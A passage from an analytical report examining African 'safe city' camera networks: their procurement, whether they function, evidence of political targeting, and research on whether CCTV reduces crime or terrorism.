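Global Voices' *Welcome to Mozambique* (2016) describes the later installation of 450 cameras in the capital, Maputo, and the neighbouring city of Matola, based on reporting by the newspaper *Canal de Moçambique*. According to the newspaper, the government gave the contract to Msumbiji Investment without considering other offers. The company belonged to a son of former President Armando Guebuza and subcontracted the work to ZTE. Mozambican law allows exceptions to competitive bidding for some national security purchases, so the lack of a tender may have been legal, but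 there was still a conflict of interest.

The IDS researchers put Mozambique's spending at $147 million, very close to the reported price of the interception project, so most of that money probably paid for equipment to monitor communications. As with Senegal, this would explain the very high spending per camera. The two countries' figures add up to $314 million, or 16% of the total.

The interception equipment was potentially much more intrusive than the cameras. ZTE told officials that the equipment could tap phones and read text messages, emails and WhatsApp messages, according to Nhanale and Nhamirre's *Surveillance as a mechanism of political control in Mozambique*. As the supplier, ZTE had reason to exaggerate, and WhatsApp encrypts its messages.

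### Did the cameras work?

The best evidence on the cameras comes from the police. Franze, Maloa and Maloa (2022), in *Como fortalecer a segurança pública em Moçambique*, interviewed 10 officers on duty at police stations in Maputo and Matola between September and December 2019. One inspector said the cameras installed since 2016 did not work, because of a conflict over whether a private company or the state should manage the system. Another officer said they were not yet operational and called this a pity, because they could have helped with many of the city's problems.

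These officers wanted working cameras and had no obvious reason to downplay them. The intelligence service or the president's office may have been using the system without telling ordinary police, but then the cameras would have done little for crime control, the purpose officials had given for them.

Even in 2016 it was hard to find out who was responsible for the system. A Maputo city councillor said the cameras were meant to reduce crime but that the city had not designed the project. A police spokesman said it did not belong to the police. The interior minister confirmed it was a government project but did not explain its cost or name the companies involved.

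One of the officers told Franze and colleagues that the cameras had a resolution of up to 3 megapixels, could film at night and record sound, and were connected to a system that stored recordings for 90 days. The officer did not mention facial recognition. A 3-megapixel image is about 2,000 pixels wide, so if a camera covers a 20-metre stretch of road, a face is about 16 pixels across. That is too few for reliable recognition, although recognition could work better with a much narrower view.

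The IDS researchers also give 450 as the number of "smart" cameras in Mozambique as of 2025. They may have reused the figure from the original project, in which case it does not show how many cameras still work or ever had recognition software. There is little sign that criminals feared the cameras. In *Estado moçambicano está a fazer pouco ou nada para combater os raptos* (2024), the Mozambican rights group CDD complained that kidnappers in Maputo did not bother with disguises, despite the expensive cameras.

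In June 2026 Mozambique's government approved a new traffic code that provides for road cameras. It said they would be used only for traffic, but had not announced a budget or timetable, according to Xinhua's *Mozambique moves to introduce points-based driver's licenses and road surveillance cameras* (2026). Maputo's city government had planned traffic cameras in 2016, but Franze and colleagues report that the project did not go ahead.

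### Do the cameras stand where the opposition is strong?

IPS reported the IDS researchers' main finding on Mozambique, that the cameras are "in locations where political opposition is concentrated". Wakabi said more cautiously in the CIVICUS interview that this was "reportedly" the case and that it suggested "targeted rather than neutral surveillance". Neither statement includes a list of locations, a measure of opposition support or a comparison with places without cameras.

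Other accounts give some locations. An inspector told Franze and colleagues that the cameras were on main roads, including 24 de Julho, 25 de Setembro, Julius Nyerere and Eduardo Mondlane avenues in Maputo, the seafront road, and National Road 4. Nhanale and Nhamirre also list parts of National Road 1, which runs north through much of the country.

The government may have chosen Maputo and Matola because they are Mozambique's two largest cities and the centre of its kidnapping problem. Of the 205 kidnappings that the interior minister reported since 2011, 133 were in Maputo city and 49 in Maputo province, which includes Matola, according to CDD's *Mais uma era de promessas e poucas accoes* (2025). Together, these make up 89% of the total. The problem was already serious when the government was buying the system. Police recorded 37 kidnappings in the two cities in 2013, up from 11 in 2012.

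If the government had placed cameras for political reasons alone, other cities would also have been likely sites. The opposition party MDM won Beira, Nampula and Quelimane in the 2013 municipal elections, but the accounts of the ZTE project do not mention cameras in any of them. Some of the cameras on National Road 1 could be near opposition areas, but it is unclear which parts of the road have them.

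The choice of streets is also ambiguous, because kidnappers and demonstrators both use the main avenues. Maputo had large protests over living conditions in 2008, 2010 and 2013, and a government that feared another might have picked the same places as one worried about kidnapping.

A proper test would compare neighbourhoods with similar crime, traffic and population but different levels of opposition support, and check whether those with more opposition support had more cameras. It would have to use election results from before the cameras were installed. The opposition has become much more prominent in Maputo since then, and its 2023 candidate for mayor, Venâncio Mondlane, claimed that fraud had denied him victory. If the researchers used recent results, the opposition support they found near cameras may have grown after the cameras were installed.

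The cameras' locations are therefore weak evidence of a political motive. Who bought them is better evidence, because a government that wanted only to catch kidnappers would be more likely to buy cameras through the police than as part of a communications interception project run from the president's military office.

### After Mozambique's October 2024 election

Mondlane ran for president in October 2024 and rejected the official result, which gave victory to Frelimo, the party that has ruled since independence. On 19 October attackers killed two of his aides. Police shot dead 350 demonstrators during the months of protests that followed, according to an Open University (2025) bulletin on Mozambique. In July 2025 prosecutors charged Mondlane over the unrest, alleging that he had acted to instigate violence.

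No one appears to have documented a case in which police used street cameras to find one of the protesters. Mozambique's police needed the cameras less than police in some other countries did, because Mondlane called for protests openly on Facebook and many people protested near their homes, often in districts far from the main avenues.

The accusations since the election mostly concern Sernic, the criminal investigation service. Civil society groups accuse the security forces of abductions and killings. allAfrica's *Mozambique Police Accused of Using Spy Networks to Pursue Government Critics* (2026) describes an investigation by the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners into claims that Sernic works for political ends. In one case, armed people abducted Vitano Singano, the leader of a small opposition party, in Beira in July 2025. His party and family blame Sernic, which denies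 it. The ZTE project is not known to have placed any cameras in Beira, so whoever took Singano probably found him by other means.

### Rwanda

Rwanda has a larger network than Senegal or Mozambique, with 849 smart cameras by the IDS researchers' count. Its cost is unknown. Huawei is a likely supplier because Gagliardone's 2019 list of Huawei contracts includes Rwanda, but the list does not show which company supplied the cameras. If all 849 were in the capital, Kigali, there would be about one for every 2,000 residents. Kigali's smart city projects have also included Wi-Fi and electronic fare cards on buses.

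Identity data could make a network of this size powerful. Rwandans receive a national identity card at 16, and the state keeps their photographs and fingerprints. Rwandans also need identification to register a SIM card. But it is unclear whether the command centre can search the identity register, or whether the police use live facial recognition.

The IDS press release mentions Rwanda only in its list of countries, and Wakabi did not describe any Rwandan case in the CIVICUS interview. The absence of described cases is weak evidence that the police use the cameras only for ordinary policing. Much of the evidence on Uganda came from its police, parliament and press, but Rwanda's press and parliament are far less likely to challenge the security services. President Paul Kagame won the 2024 election with 99% of the vote. Critics risk prison, so a Rwandan who suspected that a camera had led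 the police to a meeting would have good reason to keep quiet.

There is more evidence about phone surveillance. In 2021 Amnesty International and Forbidden Stories reported that Rwanda had selected more than 3,500 phone numbers as possible targets for Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Rwanda denied having the software. Being selected did not mean that a phone had been infected, but forensic tests found traces of Pegasus on the phone of Carine Kanimba, who was living abroad. Her father, Paul Rusesabagina, was a prominent critic of the government and was then in a Rwandan prison. The allegations, if true, show that the government was willing to spy on its critics, but not how it used its cameras.

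### Comparing the three

All three networks are much smaller than Uganda's, and the public in these countries cannot check who searches the footage or why. Senegal's security forces have an identifiable set of command centres. Mozambican officials publicly disagreed about whose cameras they had. Rwanda may have the best identity records to combine with its cameras.

The amount of evidence of abuse probably depends more on how freely people can speak than on how the police behave. A lecturer at a public university in Senegal could accuse the former government of using cameras against its opponents. Mozambican police officers complained about their cameras to researchers, but only anonymously. In Rwanda, even anonymous complaints are scarce. Senegal has the most documented abuse of the three, although it is the most democratic and the only one where the opposition has since come to power.

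## What was found in Nigeria, Mauritius, Egypt, Algeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe?

Nobody appears to have published a documented case of the authorities in these six countries using a street camera to find a political opponent. In Nigeria, most of the first cameras did not work. In Zimbabwe and Egypt, critics mainly fear what the government could do with the cameras. There is much better evidence that several of these governments have spied on critics through their phones.

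### Nigeria

Nigeria has about 10,000 smart cameras by the IDS researchers' count, more than any of the other countries. An earlier federal contract, from 2010, covered 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Lagos and Abuja and a control room at police headquarters in Abuja. An early check by the newspaper *Daily Trust*, cited by HumanIPO, found that ZTE had installed only 1,000 cameras, that none of them worked, and that vandals had damaged 130 of those in Abuja.

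Members of the House of Representatives visited the control room in May 2016. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025), a newspaper column on the scandal, police officers told them that 40 of the 1,000 cameras that had arrived were online and the rest were "down". The 40 cameras were 2% of the number in the contract.

Explanations for the failure differ. Ahmed Rufai, who had headed the state satellite company and helped to manage the project, said the system was complete in 2012 but the government never provided money to run it. He told Nigeria Communications Week that ZTE had to cover the running costs for six months. ZTE's managing director in Nigeria also blamed a lack of operating funds, and said the system shut down around 2013. One lawmaker alleged instead that ZTE had supplied substandard cameras, and another said the project was "planned to fail from the beginning".

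Rufai and ZTE both had reasons to blame somebody else, but Rufai's account could explain why people disagree about whether the cameras ever worked. Rufai recalled that during testing "you could see the whole Lagos from Abuja", while reporters from the investigative news site ICIR concluded that the Abuja cameras had not worked since the day they were installed. The cameras may have worked in tests and for a few months afterwards, then stopped working before most people noticed them. Vandals later took cables, batteries and solar panels. The federal government announced a plan to revive the network in 2018, according to AidData, but it is unclear how much it repaired.

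Rufai also said that cameras made up only 8.5% of the project, which would be about $40 million of the $470 million. Government records support the idea that most of the money went on other things. Nigeria Housing Market's *Federal Government Faces Transparency Questions Over $460m Abuja CCTV Contract* reports that, according to the finance ministry, ZTE delivered 61,970 of an expected 68,005 pieces of equipment. Only a small fraction of those delivered can have been cameras. The ministry has not explained what happened to the remaining 6,035 pieces. It released these figures only after the campaign group SERAP won a court order in 2023 and then began contempt proceedings. It says it has no detailed records of which Nigerian subcontractors received money.

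The newer cameras are mostly in Lagos, and their number is hard to establish. Onyeagoro reported that the state government added 10,000 cameras with facial recognition in 2019. But according to ITEdgeNews' *Lagos closes gaps to becoming smart city*, Lagos expected its fibre network to connect "up to 10,000 state CCTV locations". If the IDS count for Nigeria comes from that programme, it may be a target rather than the number of working cameras.

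Some cameras in Lagos do work. In March 2025 the state planned 3,000 smart cameras to catch speeding and other traffic offences, and had already fitted devices at Alapere, Mobolaji Bank Anthony Way and Allen Junction, according to Techeconomy's *Lagos to Deploy 3,000 Smart Cameras, Impose ₦50,000 Fine for Traffic Violation* (2025). In January 2026 the police opened a surveillance centre for Lagos Island and nearby areas, which the federal government built and equipped, according to Peoples Gazette's *Lagos police activate CCTV centre to boost technology-driven policing* (2026). The police say the centre lets officers notice suspicious movements early, but they have not said what counts as suspicious or whether the centre uses facial recognition.

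The clearest allegations of political spying in Nigeria concern phones. Nana Nwachukwu's chapter in the book by Roberts and Mare cites reports that two state governors bought phone interception systems from the surveillance company Circles, for $3.2 million and $4.9 million, and used them against political opponents. The systems cost a small fraction of what the camera project did, and seem to have been much more useful for political spying.

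### Mauritius

Mauritius is a long-established democracy with one of the densest camera networks in Africa. The IDS researchers count 4,143 smart cameras, or roughly one for every 300 people. Huawei supplied the system, and the police operate it from a main command centre and several smaller ones.

The public first heard of the project in the 2016/17 budget speech, about a year after Huawei's unsolicited offer. The government described it as a pilot, with smart cameras in major public areas and along main roads. Kasenally found little public information about how the pilot became a nationwide system, so the research had to rely on interviews with members of parliament, former party workers, journalists and civil society groups. The information about Huawei's offer also came from an insider.

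Besides the price being secret, it is unclear who holds the recordings. The police and Mauritius Telecom have given conflicting accounts, so a citizen who suspects that an officer has misused recordings cannot be sure where to complain. There appear to be no published figures on how many searches the police make, how many officers can make them, or how many faces are on a watchlist. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the police look up only criminal suspects.

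No one has documented the police using the cameras against the opposition. That is more reassuring than it would be in Rwanda, because Mauritians have ways to discover abuse. Auditors criticised the contract publicly, officers had to answer questions in court, and the national newspaper L'Express printed Kasenally's account of the project's origins. But none of these people obtained the full contract or the search logs, so they could easily have missed misuse inside the command centre.

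Mauritius had a surveillance scandal before its November 2024 election, when someone posted recordings online of private phone calls by politicians, journalists and others. The government ordered internet providers to block social media, reversed the order soon afterwards, and lost the election heavily. The street cameras had no known role in the recordings.

### Egypt

Most of what is publicly known about Egypt's cameras concerns the New Administrative Capital, a city the government is building in the desert about 45 kilometres east of Cairo. It covers 700 square kilometres and has room for 6.5 million people. The American company Honeywell developed the city's surveillance system, which has more than 6,000 cameras. The IDS report also gives 6,000 as the number of smart cameras in all of Egypt, so its count may include only the new city and omit any in Cairo and Alexandria.

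Honeywell said in 2019 that software in the command centre could monitor crowds and traffic, detect theft, "observe suspicious people or objects" and raise alarms. Government officials can watch live video there, but the company did not say which ones. These details come from *CCTV cameras will watch over Egyptians in new high-tech capital*, an early 2023 article by Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service. Honeywell had published no update on the project by then, and neither the company nor the government answered the reporter's questions.

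According to Afef Abrougui's chapter on Egypt in the book by Roberts and Mare, the city's planners also want to combine the video with data from phone trackers, digital checkpoints and gates at public transport stations. Residents use smart cards and a single app to open doors, pay bills and make complaints. If all of this works, the authorities could follow residents without facial recognition, because their cards and phones would record their journeys.

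Egyptian officials say the cameras are for safety and crime detection. Critics, including the researcher Hossam el-Hamalawy, whom Abrougui quotes, think President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi also wants a capital where the 2011 uprising could not happen again. This is plausible, since moving the ministries away from the crowds of central Cairo would make them harder to besiege. But the distance and the high cost of housing would provide much of that protection even without cameras.

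One new resident, a software engineer, told Context that the cameras would make life easier and asked what was wrong with using them to eliminate crime. Heba Ahmed, who was about to move there, found them worrying because of Egypt's record of repression. Neither they nor the digital rights experts in the article described an actual misuse.

Egypt also has cameras outside its new capital. In 2018, parliament approved a bill requiring shops and restaurants to install them. When Egypt hosted the UN climate summit in 2022, taxis for the delegates carried cameras that recorded sound and video and were connected to a "security observatory". The delegates included many activists, but it is not known whether anyone used the recordings against them.

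The documented political targeting in Egypt was through phones and social media. Researchers found repeated attempts in 2023 to infect former MP Ahmed Eltantawy's phone with Predator spyware after he announced a bid for the presidency. An Egyptian rights group counted 300 arrests over social media posts between mid-2013 and early 2021.

### Algeria

Algeria has about 5,000 smart cameras. Yosr Jouini found in the IDS chapter that the authorities introduced them to manage traffic and fight crime, and that the security forces then became their main users. Huawei had a contract in Algeria by 2019.

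Police normally run street cameras in countries that buy them to fight crime, so the security forces' role does not itself prove repurposing. Using the cameras to identify protesters would be repurposing. Officers had many opportunities to do this during the Hirak, the mass protest movement that began in February 2019 and helped force President Abdelaziz Bouteflika from office. Protesters marched through central Algiers every Friday for months, so the police knew when and where to point a camera.

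There is no confirmed case of Algerian police using the cameras to identify a marcher. Courts have jailed many Algerian activists over Facebook posts, which the police could read without any cameras. It is unclear how many of the 5,000 cameras use facial recognition and which agencies can search the recordings. Protesters' fears of being identified are reasonable, but the evidence only supports a claim about who controls the system.

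### Zambia

ZTE finished Zambia's safe city system in 2022. China: Technosphere's *How China Built its Technosphere in Zambia* describes a national command centre in Lusaka and 11 regional sites. The $210 million project also included a police radio system and 36 communication towers, according to Sam Phiri and Kiss Abraham's chapter in Roberts and Mare's book. The IDS researchers count 1,600 smart cameras.

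Zambia has had very little terrorism, so its government cannot use that threat to justify the cameras as Kenya's or Nigeria's can. Biometric Update reports that the researchers found the scale of surveillance often far exceeds the threat. The article does not name any country, but this criticism seems to apply to Zambia. The government could reply that it bought the system for ordinary crime, traffic and emergencies, and that police radios are useful in any country. To judge that reply, one would need to know how much of the $210 million was spent on cameras and what problem they were meant to solve.

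Winning votes may be another motive. The Patriotic Front, which governed Zambia from 2011 to 2021, borrowed heavily from China for infrastructure. Li (2026) argues in *Chinese Digital Engagement in Zambia* that the party used infrastructure projects to win votes and presented digital ones as signs of modernisation. A politician may want a command centre because it looks modern, with no particular plan to spy on anyone, but the next government will still inherit equipment it can use for spying.

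Hakainde Hichilema's party, the UPND, condemned Zambia's safe city project while in opposition, won the 2021 election, and then completed the project. Phiri and Abraham see this as a sign that the new government wanted to strengthen its own control. A more innocent explanation is that most of the money was already committed, and the country would still have owed the debt if the system had been left unfinished. The decision shows that the party's objections were not strong enough to stop the project, but it doesn't show what the party planned to do with the cameras.

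The political cases in the chapter do not involve cameras. Thomas Zg'ambo, who runs an investigative website, was certain that the authorities had tried to intercept his communications, and he took a mobile phone company to court. Wilson Pondamali, another journalist, was less sure that surveillance had led to his detention and said, "We don't have facts that they were following us." Fred M'membe, an opposition leader, said he had confronted officers who were following him in person. The authorities can also prevent rallies by using a 1955 public order law to stop processions without a permit. They have increasingly used this law against the opposition, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Zambia* (2026).

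### Zimbabwe

The number of cameras in Zimbabwe is unknown. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) reports that the police installed cameras in Harare and Bulawayo, and that Huawei and Hikvision led the introduction of facial recognition in the main cities. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that the government also made facial recognition deals with Mulk International, a Dubai company, for a planned development called Zim Cyber City.

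Both articles emphasise that the cameras are in places where the opposition is strong. As in Mozambique, this is weak evidence of the motive, because Harare and Bulawayo are also the country's two largest cities. About 3.1 million of Zimbabwe's 15.2 million people live in the two provinces, according to census figures in Paradigm Initiative's *Smart Cities, Safe Citizens* (2024). Opposition parties have won most urban seats since 2000, so cameras in almost any large town would be among opposition voters.

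The critics who told the IDS researchers they feared facial recognition had good reasons. Zimbabwe's security forces have abducted and tortured activists, and the government has a data-sharing deal with CloudWalk, a facial recognition company. CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025) finds that the government uses AI mostly in identity systems and smart city projects, which would be powerful if officials linked them. But there is no public evidence that police have used facial recognition to identify a critic, and it isn't clear how many cameras can recognise faces.

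### Government, supplier or scale?

The table compares these six countries with Uganda and Senegal, which have the most direct reports of political use. It uses a change of power through an election as a rough measure of democracy. The numbers of people per camera are approximate and depend on the IDS counts being right.

| Country | Opposition has won power since 2014 | Main known supplier | People per smart camera | Best evidence of political use of cameras |
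|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | Yes | Huawei | 300 | None found |
| Nigeria | Yes | ZTE | 23,000 | None found |
| Zambia | Yes | ZTE | 13,000 | None found |
| Senegal | Yes | Huawei | 37,000 | Academic's claim about arrests |
| Egypt | No | Honeywell | 19,000 | Fear |
| Algeria | No | Huawei, probably | 9,000 | Security forces' control, fear |
| Zimbabwe | No | Huawei, Hikvision | Unknown | Camera locations, fear |
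| Uganda | No | Huawei | 10,000 | Police statement about arrests |

The scale of a country's camera network does not predict whether its government uses it for political purposes. Mauritius has more than 100 times as many cameras per person as Senegal, but the allegation of political arrests comes from Senegal. Nigeria reportedly has the most cameras, but nobody knows how many of them work.

The supplier is not a good predictor of political use either. Huawei built the systems in Uganda, Senegal and Mauritius, but there are reports of political use only in Uganda and Senegal. A proper test would also need countries without Chinese equipment, but Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries in the IDS study, as Nyabiage reported. Egypt's new capital is the closest comparison. Honeywell's system there gives officials live video and crowd monitoring, much like the Chinese systems, so buying from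 an American company did not remove the risk.

The type of government probably matters more, but the table does not show this. Of the two countries with direct reports, one is authoritarian and one is a democracy. If authoritarian governments were more likely to use cameras against critics, we would expect reports from Egypt and Algeria, which have both jailed many people for their political views, but there are none. Their governments may rely on other methods, or they may use the cameras without anyone finding out.

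The second possibility is hard to rule out because camera surveillance leaves its targets with little evidence. Spyware can leave traces on a phone that experts abroad can examine, and someone on trial for a Facebook post knows what the police read, but a person whose face matched a watchlist may never find out. Researchers will therefore tend to find more phone surveillance than camera surveillance, even if camera surveillance is more common.

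Mauritius bought its surveillance system as secretly as an authoritarian government might have, but its auditors, courts and newspapers later uncovered some of the details, and voters could remove the government that signed the deal. In Egypt, the public has had to rely largely on what Honeywell chose to announce in 2019.

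## Do the systems reduce crime or terrorism?

Nobody appears to have properly measured whether safe city cameras reduce crime in any of the 11 countries. Studies elsewhere, mostly in Britain and the US, suggest that ordinary street cameras reduce crime modestly in some places but have no clear effect in city centres or on violence. There is even less evidence about terrorism.

### What the researchers found

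According to the press release that IPS ran, the researchers found "no compelling evidence" that the systems reduce terrorism or serious crime. Biometric Update reports that the finding covers "overall crime", which is broader.

The finding is a good reason to doubt official claims of success. But without good studies that looked for a fall in crime and found none, it is not enough to conclude that the cameras are useless.

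CMS reports few prosecutions based on footage. This is somewhat stronger evidence, because if footage often helped to convict criminals, it should appear in court records. But footage can also lead police to a suspect who then confesses, and crimes that cameras deter never reach court.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the systems reduce crime or terrorism. Jili wrote for EPIC that nobody could audit the data and algorithms behind Kenya's system, so its benefits couldn't be proved without data from the system itself.

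### How to measure the effect

A sound evaluation compares the change in crime where cameras were installed with the change in a similar area without them. Suppose crimes in a district with new cameras fall from 1,000 a year to 900, while crimes in a similar district without cameras rise from 1,000 to 1,050. Without cameras, the first district would probably also have had about 1,050 crimes, so the cameras prevented about 150 of them, or 14%. If crimes in the comparison district had also fallen to 900, the cameras would probably have had no effect.

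Evaluators also need to check for displacement, where criminals move to nearby streets. To do this, they should measure crime in the streets around the cameras and compare it with crime in an area further away.

Police figures can make cameras look less effective or more effective than they are. Cameras may reveal crimes that would otherwise go unreported, which makes crime appear to rise. Governments also tend to install cameras after an unusually bad year, and crime would probably have fallen afterwards without them. Hospital records and surveys of victims can help with the first problem. Choosing at random which neighbourhoods get cameras first would help with the second, and would cost a government little if it already planned to install them in stages.

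### Huawei's figures

Huawei's best-known claim is that crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. A Huawei press release on wallstreet-online, *Huawei Hosts Safe City Summit in Africa*, credits the figure to the Kenyan police's annual report. But CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019) found that the police had reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities with the equipment. Coda Story, an online magazine, reports that Huawei has since removed the claim from its website.

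The figures could still be consistent. If the streets with cameras had a tenth of Nairobi's crime, a 46% fall there would reduce the city's total by less than 5%. In Mombasa, crime would have had to rise on streets without cameras, which might mean that criminals had simply moved. Even if the 46% figure is accurate, it does not show that the cameras caused the fall, because Huawei offered no comparison area.

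Critics often reply that Nairobi's crime was above its pre-installation level by 2017. This argument has the same weakness, since crime might have been higher still without cameras. Reported crimes in the city also vary a lot. The Africa-China Reporting Project counts 7,434 in 2017. Uhuru, writing for the Edgelands Institute, which studies urban security, cites a 14.4% rise in one year, from 5,844 to 6,686, probably between 2021 and 2022. These figures do not fit the "steady rise" over nearly a decade that Coda Story reports, and changes this large could easily make a modest benefit or harm from cameras hard to detect.

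Huawei's other claims are even harder to check. CSIS describes a presentation in which the company said that violent crime in an unnamed "XX Safe City" fell by 15%, emergency response times dropped from 10 minutes to 4.5, and citizen satisfaction rose from 60.2% to 98.3%. The presentation gave no dates or sources.

In IT-Online's *Counting the economic benefit of safe cities* (2016), Huawei Kenya's chief executive, Dean Yu, said that video and vehicle records also raised conviction rates. This is plausible, but few prosecutions have been based on footage, which is evidence against it. The article also reports that hotel occupancy in Nairobi rose by as much as 70% in a year. Visitors were probably returning after a series of al-Shabaab attacks, and might have come back without the cameras.

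Kenyans do not seem convinced that surveillance technology reduces crime. In a 2022 National Crime Research Centre survey cited by Coda Story, only 4.2% of respondents named technology such as CCTV as an effective way to reduce crime, while most chose community policing. The survey measured public opinion, not the technology's effect on crime.

### What studies of ordinary cameras found

In *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019), Piza, Welsh and colleagues combined 76 evaluations, each with before-and-after figures and a comparison area. On average, crime was 13% lower with cameras than it would otherwise have been.

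The table shows how much the effect varied. Most of the figures come from *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, updated 2021), a summary by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales.

| Place, crime or type of scheme | Studies | Average effect on crime |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
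| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant effect |
| Drug crime | 6 | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant effect |
| Staff watching live | 54 | 15% lower |
| Cameras with several other measures | 14 | 34% lower |
| Cameras alone | 36 | No significant effect |

"No significant effect" means the difference was small enough to be due to chance, not necessarily that it was zero. Crime was about 8% lower where cameras were the only measure, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. For violent crime, the estimate was about 4%.

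Only six of the 50 studies that checked nearby areas found displacement, so cameras do not usually just move crime around the corner.

Experts disagree about the quality of the review by Piza and colleagues. The College of Policing thinks it rules out most forms of bias. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, rated it "low" on a standard checklist, partly because it did not assess the risk of bias in each study. They also convert the same overall result into a 10% reduction in crime instead of 13%. Both the College and Gaffney and colleagues agree that the average effect is modest and that results vary widely between places.

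### Would African cities get the same results?

Of the 76 studies, 34 were from the UK and 24 from the US, and the College of Policing names no African country among the rest. The effect was larger in the UK than elsewhere. A later review, *The internationalisation of CCTV surveillance*, also found modest reductions that varied by country. Because the effect varies, an average from mostly rich countries is a weak guide to the effect in Kampala or Lusaka.

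Safe city cameras mostly cover main roads and city centres, and the review found no clear effect from cameras in city centres. The systems do have the advantage of command centres where staff can watch live footage, and many packages include police radios. In 13 English schemes that Gaffney and colleagues describe, control rooms often had no direct line to the police, so staff who saw a crime had to dial 999.

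A command centre helps only if the cameras work and officers can reach the scene. Most of Nigeria's first federal cameras did not work, and Ugandan MPs have complained of missing or useless footage. In the English schemes, the government offered money specifically for CCTV, which encouraged towns to apply for cameras they might not have needed and to overlook alternatives. Countries with Chinese loans may have had a similar problem.

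The reviewed studies tested ordinary CCTV, so they do not show how much facial recognition or number plate recognition adds. Plate readers might help with vehicle crime, which cameras already seem to reduce. Facial recognition can help find known suspects, but it is less useful against a first-time robber who is not on a watchlist, and false alerts can waste officers' time.

Even the average effect might not justify the cost. If Nairobi's cameras reduced crime by 13%, they prevented about 1,000 reported crimes in the year the city recorded 6,686. At that rate, Kenya's $219 million would prevent about 10,000 crimes over 10 years, at roughly $22,000 each. The true cost per crime could be lower, because many crimes go unreported and the money also bought radios and cameras for Mombasa. It could also be higher, because running costs may be extra. Gaffney and colleagues report low average returns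 from the English schemes too, partly because car theft, one of the crimes that cameras reduce most, does relatively little financial damage.

### Cape Town

South Africa is not one of the 11 countries, but evidence from there may be more relevant than evidence from British car parks. *Data-Driven Crime-Fighting* (Okbandrias, 2026) examines Cape Town's use of CCTV, drones, gunshot detectors, and cameras worn by officers or mounted in vehicles. The city and provincial governments had also put more officers into high-crime areas and introduced a system to coordinate emergency responses.

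The police detected more crimes and arrested more people, but there was little evidence that crime fell in the worst areas. Okbandrias blames the national police service's limited capacity and poor cooperation between levels of government. An arrest does little to reduce crime if detectives cannot build a case and the suspect is soon released.

The study relies on descriptive statistics, so it cannot show whether crime would have risen without the technology. Cape Town's political problems are partly specific to the city, because it runs much of the technology while the national police investigate serious crimes. In Kenya and Uganda, the national police run the cameras. But any country that buys cameras faster than it trains detectives could have the same basic problem, which is also why a police force's count of camera-assisted arrests does not measure safety.

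### Why terrorism is harder to measure

Major attacks are so rare that even a good evaluation might not detect an effect. Suppose a city suffers one every five years on average. Even if new cameras have no effect, there is a 37% chance of no attack in the next five years, and the government could easily credit the cameras for that.

Cameras probably deter terrorists less than they deter thieves, because some attackers expect to die and many want publicity. They may be more useful during or after an attack, as they reportedly were in the 2019 Nairobi hotel siege. That could save lives without reducing the number of attacks.

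### Do Senegal and Zambia face a serious threat?

According to the press release, Senegal and Zambia have "no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges". The claim about terrorism is wrong for Senegal. Wakabi's description in the CIVICUS interview, "relatively low terrorism threats", is easier to defend.

The threat comes from Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda-linked armed group fighting Mali's government. The Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, reported that JNIM's attacks in Mali's Kayes region, which borders Senegal, increased sevenfold between 2021 and 2024 (Africanews, 2025). The institute also said that JNIM was trying to infiltrate eastern Senegal.

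On 1 July 2025 JNIM attacked Diboli, a Malian town 2 kilometres from Kidira, Senegal. *Beyond Jihadism* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that the group kidnapped six Senegalese truck drivers that September and released them a day later. It also attacked convoys of fuel tankers from Senegal that month, according to Janes' *JNIM attacks on fuel tanker convoys in western Mali underline broader risks* (2025). The war in Mali has since intensified. Africanews (2026) describes the coordinated attacks of 25 April 2026, which killed Mali's defence minister, as the largest by an armed group there since 2012. In September 2026, militants killed more than 100 soldiers in central Mali, according to The Straits Times' *Al Qaeda-linked militants kill more than 100 Malian soldiers in attack* (2026).

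Even so, Senegal has not suffered a large jihadist attack. A February 2026 report, summarised by The Gambia Journal, found that JNIM had stayed out of the country to avoid provoking its well-organised security forces. Armstrong thinks the border area will probably escape serious destabilisation.

The recent attacks cannot have been Senegal's reason for buying the cameras, because it signed the loan for them in February 2018, before JNIM's expansion in Kayes. The government was already concerned about the border, though, and had set up an elite gendarmerie unit there with EU money in 2017.

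The press release is probably closer to the truth about terrorism in Zambia, which has had very little. It gives no figures for murder, robbery or kidnapping, so its claim about serious crime is hard to accept for either country. Wakabi goes further, saying that surveillance "far exceeds any actual or perceived security threat" across the countries studied. That is too sweeping. Kenya has a history of al-Shabaab attacks and Mozambique has many kidnappings, so both face a serious threat, though their surveillance might still be excessive.

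### Would city cameras help on Senegal's border?

Senegal's nearly 500 cameras are in 13 cities, and the command centres that Niang names are all in the west, far from Kidira. The Tambacounda region on the border covers 42,000 square kilometres and has only 23 people per square kilometre, so a street camera there would record very little.

In Armstrong's interviews, residents asked for more security posts and aerial surveillance, as well as better roads, schools and clinics. Near Gabou, where seven masked men robbed people returning from market in October 2025, patrols pass once a month and the nearest security post is 25 kilometres away. In some villages people must walk 1 or 2 kilometres to get a phone signal before they can report a crime. The government moved partly in this direction in April 2026 by sending three new rapid surveillance and intervention units to the border regions, according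 to ADF Magazine's *In Senegal Building Civilian Trust Key to Fight Against Terrorism* (2026).

Some camera technology could still help. Plate readers at Kidira could detect known vehicles on the main road between Dakar and Bamako, though many people cross the border informally elsewhere. If JNIM planned an attack in Dakar, city cameras might help police trace the attackers, and facial recognition might identify them before the attack if their photos were on a watchlist. These uses support some cameras at particular places but do little to justify a network across 13 cities.

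## Are the systems lawful?

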